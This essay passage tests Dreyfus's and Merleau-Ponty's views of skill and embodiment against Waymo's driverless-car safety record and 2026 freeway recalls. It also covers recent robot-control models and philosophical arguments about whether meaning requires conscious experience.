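Dreyfus illustrates the last three stages with a driver leaving a freeway on a curved off-ramp. The competent driver considers the speed, the road surface and how urgent the trip is, concludes that the car is going too fast, and then chooses whether to ease off the accelerator, lift their foot or brake. They are relieved if they get around the curve and shaken if the car starts to skid. A proficient driver approaching a curve in the rain feels at once that the speed is dangerous but still has to choose how to slow down,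 whereas an expert just slows down, usually without noticing.

Dreyfus thought nobody could get past the third stage without becoming emotionally involved. Good and bad experiences strengthen the responses that worked and weaken the ones that didn't. A learner who retreats to the rules, and so can blame any mistake on whoever supplied them, stops improving.

This is believable as a description of people, although a bad skid can also make a driver so nervous that they avoid freeways. But it combines two requirements, that the results of past actions change how the learner responds and that the learner feels something about those results. Engineers can meet the first without the second, because in reinforcement learning an algorithm adjusts a network according to a numerical score. Dreyfus knew about this research in 2002 but still counted a network's lack of feelings against it.

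### Waymo's safety record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its cars carry cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Broadly, neural networks turn the readings into a description of nearby vehicles, people and objects. The software combines this with a detailed map and predicts where everything might be in a few seconds. It then compares possible paths for safety, legality and progress, and steers along the best one. Like the early robot Shakey, the car relies on a model of its surroundings, but it updates the model many times a second.

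Driving software can calculate whether a car is taking an off-ramp too fast, which Dreyfus's expert driver feels. A car that takes a curve of radius *r* at speed *v* accelerates sideways at *v*²/*r*. If the radius is 60 meters and the software keeps this acceleration below 3 meters per second squared, it has to slow the car to about 13 meters per second, or 30 miles an hour. Dreyfus warned that drivers can lose valuable time by deliberating, but a computer does this calculation almost instantly.

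Waymo compares its cars' crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. Over 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. That is 82 percent fewer, or roughly 180 crashes instead of 1,020. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had about 404.

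Part of the difference may come from the choice of comparison. Waymo raised the human crash rate to account for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, and the human drivers in the comparison include drunk and exhausted ones. But Waymo made no such adjustment for crashes that caused serious injury or death, and its cars had 95 percent fewer of these, an even larger difference. Assuming the cars have no feelings, a machine can evidently drive well on city streets without being elated or shaken.

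Dreyfus could answer that driving well means more than not hurting anyone. A car that drives badly through roadworks without hitting a worker adds nothing to these figures. Waymo's comparison with human drivers also leaves out freeways, where its cars had the most trouble in 2026.

### Cones, patrol cars and a hidden officer

In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo told NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, that its cars had driven past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times in April. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into a closed lane while construction was under way. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognize the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

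Only in the first case did the software fail to recognize something. In the second, it may have detected the zone but given it too little weight. Waymo had a similar problem with floods. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars on faster roads that detected a flooded lane they might not be able to cross, and slowed down but didn't stop.

A person sees a row of cones, gaps included, as a barrier, and knows it is there to keep cars away from the people working behind it. Software that looks for a clear path treats a gap wide enough for a car as free space unless something else in the system rules it out.

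The most revealing incident happened on November 6 on Interstate 280, where the California Highway Patrol was holding back traffic while it cleared debris. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes a Waymo car approaching the stopped traffic, edging toward an opening near the patrol cars and hesitating. An officer swerved into the gap, and the Waymo eventually got back in line. Human drivers could also see the opening, but they understood that it was off limits because the police were holding everyone back. The car seems to have failed to grasp what the situation meant to people, but the video can't prove this, because the software might simply have misidentified a patrol car.

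Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports another case, in which a Waymo car followed a police officer's traffic directions until something temporarily hid the officer, and a collision followed. If a truck passes between a human driver and an officer with a raised hand, the driver assumes that the officer is still there and still wants them to wait. Merleau-Ponty thought that we perceive the hidden sides of a cube in much the same way. But this is the easiest failure to correct, since a program can keep an instruction in force until someone cancels it. Waymo completed an update on November 6.

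### Whether more training would be enough

Waymo had already tried to correct the problem with construction zones in June, when it installed software that recognized them better, gave them more priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more incidents involving closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, including three cars that entered a closure on Route 101 on November 5. Another three incidents followed on November 9. According to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in every state. It reported no collisions or injuries from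 these incidents, and at the end of November it was still working on a remedy.

The same pattern appeared with school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a bus and then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm still out. According to Claims Journal, most of the violations investigators are now examining happened after Waymo said it had deployed a fix.

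Suppose engineers program a driverless car to put avoiding closed lanes above avoiding any other hazard. A truck with failed brakes comes up behind the car, and the only escape is an empty closed lane. A sensible driver would go through the cones, because they know what the cones are there to prevent. The engineers can add an exception for trucks, but this starts the same regress that Dreyfus found in Minsky's frames.

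The record since June doesn't show that training must fail, though. A network can learn from examples without anyone writing the exceptions down, and eleven incidents in six weeks are hard to interpret without knowing how many closures the cars handled correctly or how often people make the same mistake. The knowledge the car seemed to lack is also available to other machines. If someone describes the traffic break to a current language model, its answer will be to wait behind the patrol cars. So the incident on Interstate 280 shows a limit of that car's software rather than of artificial systems in general.

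Waymo's response to the incidents is better evidence for Dreyfus's point about involvement. In April and May, the company's Field Safety Committee reviewed them and restricted freeway driving, and the company later changed the software. In Dreyfus's account of expertise, the person who makes a mistake also minds it and learns from it. At Waymo, the car made the mistake, a committee decided that it was a mistake, and engineers corrected it. This has a great advantage, because one car's error can improve thousands of others, while a driver who skids mainly teaches themselves. But the car depends on people to judge that driving through a work site without hitting anyone counts as a failure.

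### Robots that follow instructions

Engineers have begun to use the knowledge in language models to control machines that move. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes vision-language-action models, which learn from language, images and records of robot movements. These models treat robot commands as another language. Given a camera image and the instruction to put the carrot in the pot, such a model produces the commands for the robot's arm.

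The best of these models now handle unfamiliar objects well. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) tested VLAct on a real robot, with ten attempts at each task. It succeeded 92.5 percent of the time on short tasks it had trained on, and 90 percent of the time when an egg, a pepper or garlic replaced a carrot. On the longer task of clearing a table, its score fell only from 86.6 to 82.5 percent when an unfamiliar toy chicken was added, while the score of a comparison model without the same preparation fell from 73.3 to 47.5 percent.

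In *Qwen-VLA* (2026), a robot moved its gripper toward sunglasses, a plush doll and a toy duck on request. Its robot training had included none of these objects and almost no examples of approaching something. The researchers attribute this ability to the model's general training on language and images. So although the robot has a body, its ability to pick out a duck probably came from people's photographs and descriptions of ducks, and owed little to its own history of reaching for things.

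Unfamiliar tasks are harder for robots than unfamiliar objects. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) found that π0.5, a widely used model, succeeded in only 24 percent of attempts at tasks it had not trained on. It succeeded at closing a microwave but failed at closing a laptop, though to a person these are obviously the same sort of action. But π0.5 also failed every attempt at some tasks it had trained on, such as placing cups, so not all its failures came from missing a similarity between tasks.

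Newer models do better. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) reports a model trained on more than 100,000 hours of real robot movements. The model succeeded in 57.4 percent of attempts on a large set of household tasks, 10.8 percentage points above the previous best, and improved most on combinations of actions that it had not trained on. However, the tests took place in simulated kitchens, without the sticking drawers of a real kitchen or an owner's preferences about how things are done.

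Some reported gains are also so small that chance could explain them. *VLaRL* (2026) added corrections learned in simulation to a model that pushed blocks and stacked cups. Successes rose from 16 to 23 out of 40 with unfamiliar blocks, and from 22 to 25 out of 40 with unfamiliar cups.

### A robot that learns its own shape

Learning to use an arm is different from learning what sort of body one has. In 2006 the roboticists Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built a four-legged robot whose software had no information about how its parts fitted together. The robot made a movement, and its sensors recorded how the body tilted. The software then produced several models of the body that could explain the readings, and chose a next movement for which the models predicted different results, so that the outcome would help it choose between them. Once the software had a good model, it used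 that model to find a way of walking. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the model's predictions stopped matching the readings, so the software revised the model and found a different gait.

Like the body schema, this self-model guides movement, changes when the body changes and lets the robot reach the same goal by other means. Merleau-Ponty's insect also uses another leg in place of a lost one, but not when an experimenter has only tied the leg down. The robot would probably treat a tied leg as a change in its body, because its sensor readings would again differ from its predictions.

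The self-model also covers the whole robot in the same way, whatever the robot is doing, while a person leaning on a desk mainly feels their hands. The robot's software tries out gaits in simulation before using one, but a person signing their name in the sand with a foot doesn't seem to rehearse first. Merleau-Ponty would have thought this last difference important, though anyone who explains habits by internal models would dispute it.

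A more important difference is that the body schema makes some actions inviting. Wertheimer's viewers came to see the tilted room in the mirror as a place they could walk across. The robot's model predicts what each movement would do, but it gives the robot no reason to prefer one movement over another. Bongard and his colleagues supplied the goal of moving forward. A vulnerable robot like the one Man and Damasio proposed could use the same sort of model to protect itself, which would make the model more like a body schema.

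### Whether having a body is enough

One could argue that a robot arm reaching for a toy duck already has a modest form of motor intentionality. It reaches toward the duck itself, it can miss, and a well-built arm will adjust its reach if someone moves the duck.

Dreyfus set two conditions for skilled movement to count as someone's own action. The situation must draw the movement out of them, and they must be able to stop if they want to. The second condition excludes a patient whose arm moves because of an electrode in the brain. The robot arm arguably meets the first condition, since its movements depend on the duck's position at every moment. It can also stop, but only when the task is complete or someone tells it to, and nothing in it clearly corresponds to wanting to stop.

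The argument for modest intentionality succeeds if "modest intentionality" means only that a movement has a target and adjusts to it, which is also true of a guided missile's movement. Such movement really does resemble an animal's, but it gives the robot no world of significance, because the duck is something to approach only while the instruction lasts.

Nguyen and Chen (2026), in *Consciousness and Embodiment in Artificial Intelligence*, use Merleau-Ponty to argue that a body gives human beings a live, unified experience that machines cannot replicate. They call the bodies that engineers give AI systems "simulated embodiments" and say these lack emotional self-awareness and a sense of subjectivity. On this view, skilled movement does not make a software-controlled body a lived body.

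Nguyen and Chen are right that control is not enough. A crane operator controls a crane without giving it a point of view, and replacing the operator with software doesn't obviously change that. But "simulated" is the wrong word for the body of a robot that really knocks over a cup. Requiring emotional self-awareness is also too strict, because a newborn baby has a lived body but probably isn't aware of its own emotions as such. Nguyen and Chen could avoid this problem by requiring only some subjective experience, but they would then need a reason to think that no machine could have any. That reason can't be that machines have only simulated bodies, because Nguyen and Chen call those bodies simulated on the grounds that subjectivity is missing.

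Masi (2026) makes consciousness the central issue in *Can There Be Meaning Without Conscious Experience?*. He accepts that bodies, cameras and human feedback may improve what he calls functional grounding, which is roughly how well a system's symbols work in dealing with things. But he argues that these additions don't explain why the symbols should mean anything to the system. He thinks this kind of meaning plausibly requires conscious experience, so a robot could behave exactly as a person does and still lack it.

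Masi also mentions weaknesses in the reasoning of language models, but these are no longer good evidence, and his main argument doesn't depend on them. One of his illustrations is the drawing that looks like a vase one moment and two faces the next. Since the ink stays the same, he infers that a mind must turn the physical pattern into a meaningful whole. The drawing does show that the pattern alone doesn't determine what someone sees. But a network could also settle on one interpretation and later switch to the other, so the switch doesn't show that consciousness is needed.

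Masi reasonably counts Merleau-Ponty among the philosophers who find meaning in the structure of conscious experience. But Masi's idea of a mind that converts meaningless patterns into meaning is close to the intellectualism that Merleau-Ponty rejected. Merleau-Ponty denied that readers start with meaningless marks of ink.

The claim that meaning for a subject requires a subject who experiences it is still hard to deny, and it fits Merleau-Ponty's use of *sens*. But we can't use it to determine which machines have experiences. Masi says that he cannot demonstrate that other people are conscious, and infers it from their likeness to him. A robot is like him in some ways and unlike him in others, so he would need to explain which similarities and differences matter.

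Consciousness alone would not have kept the car on Interstate 280 in its lane either. A fully conscious tourist who had never come across a traffic break might also edge toward the opening.
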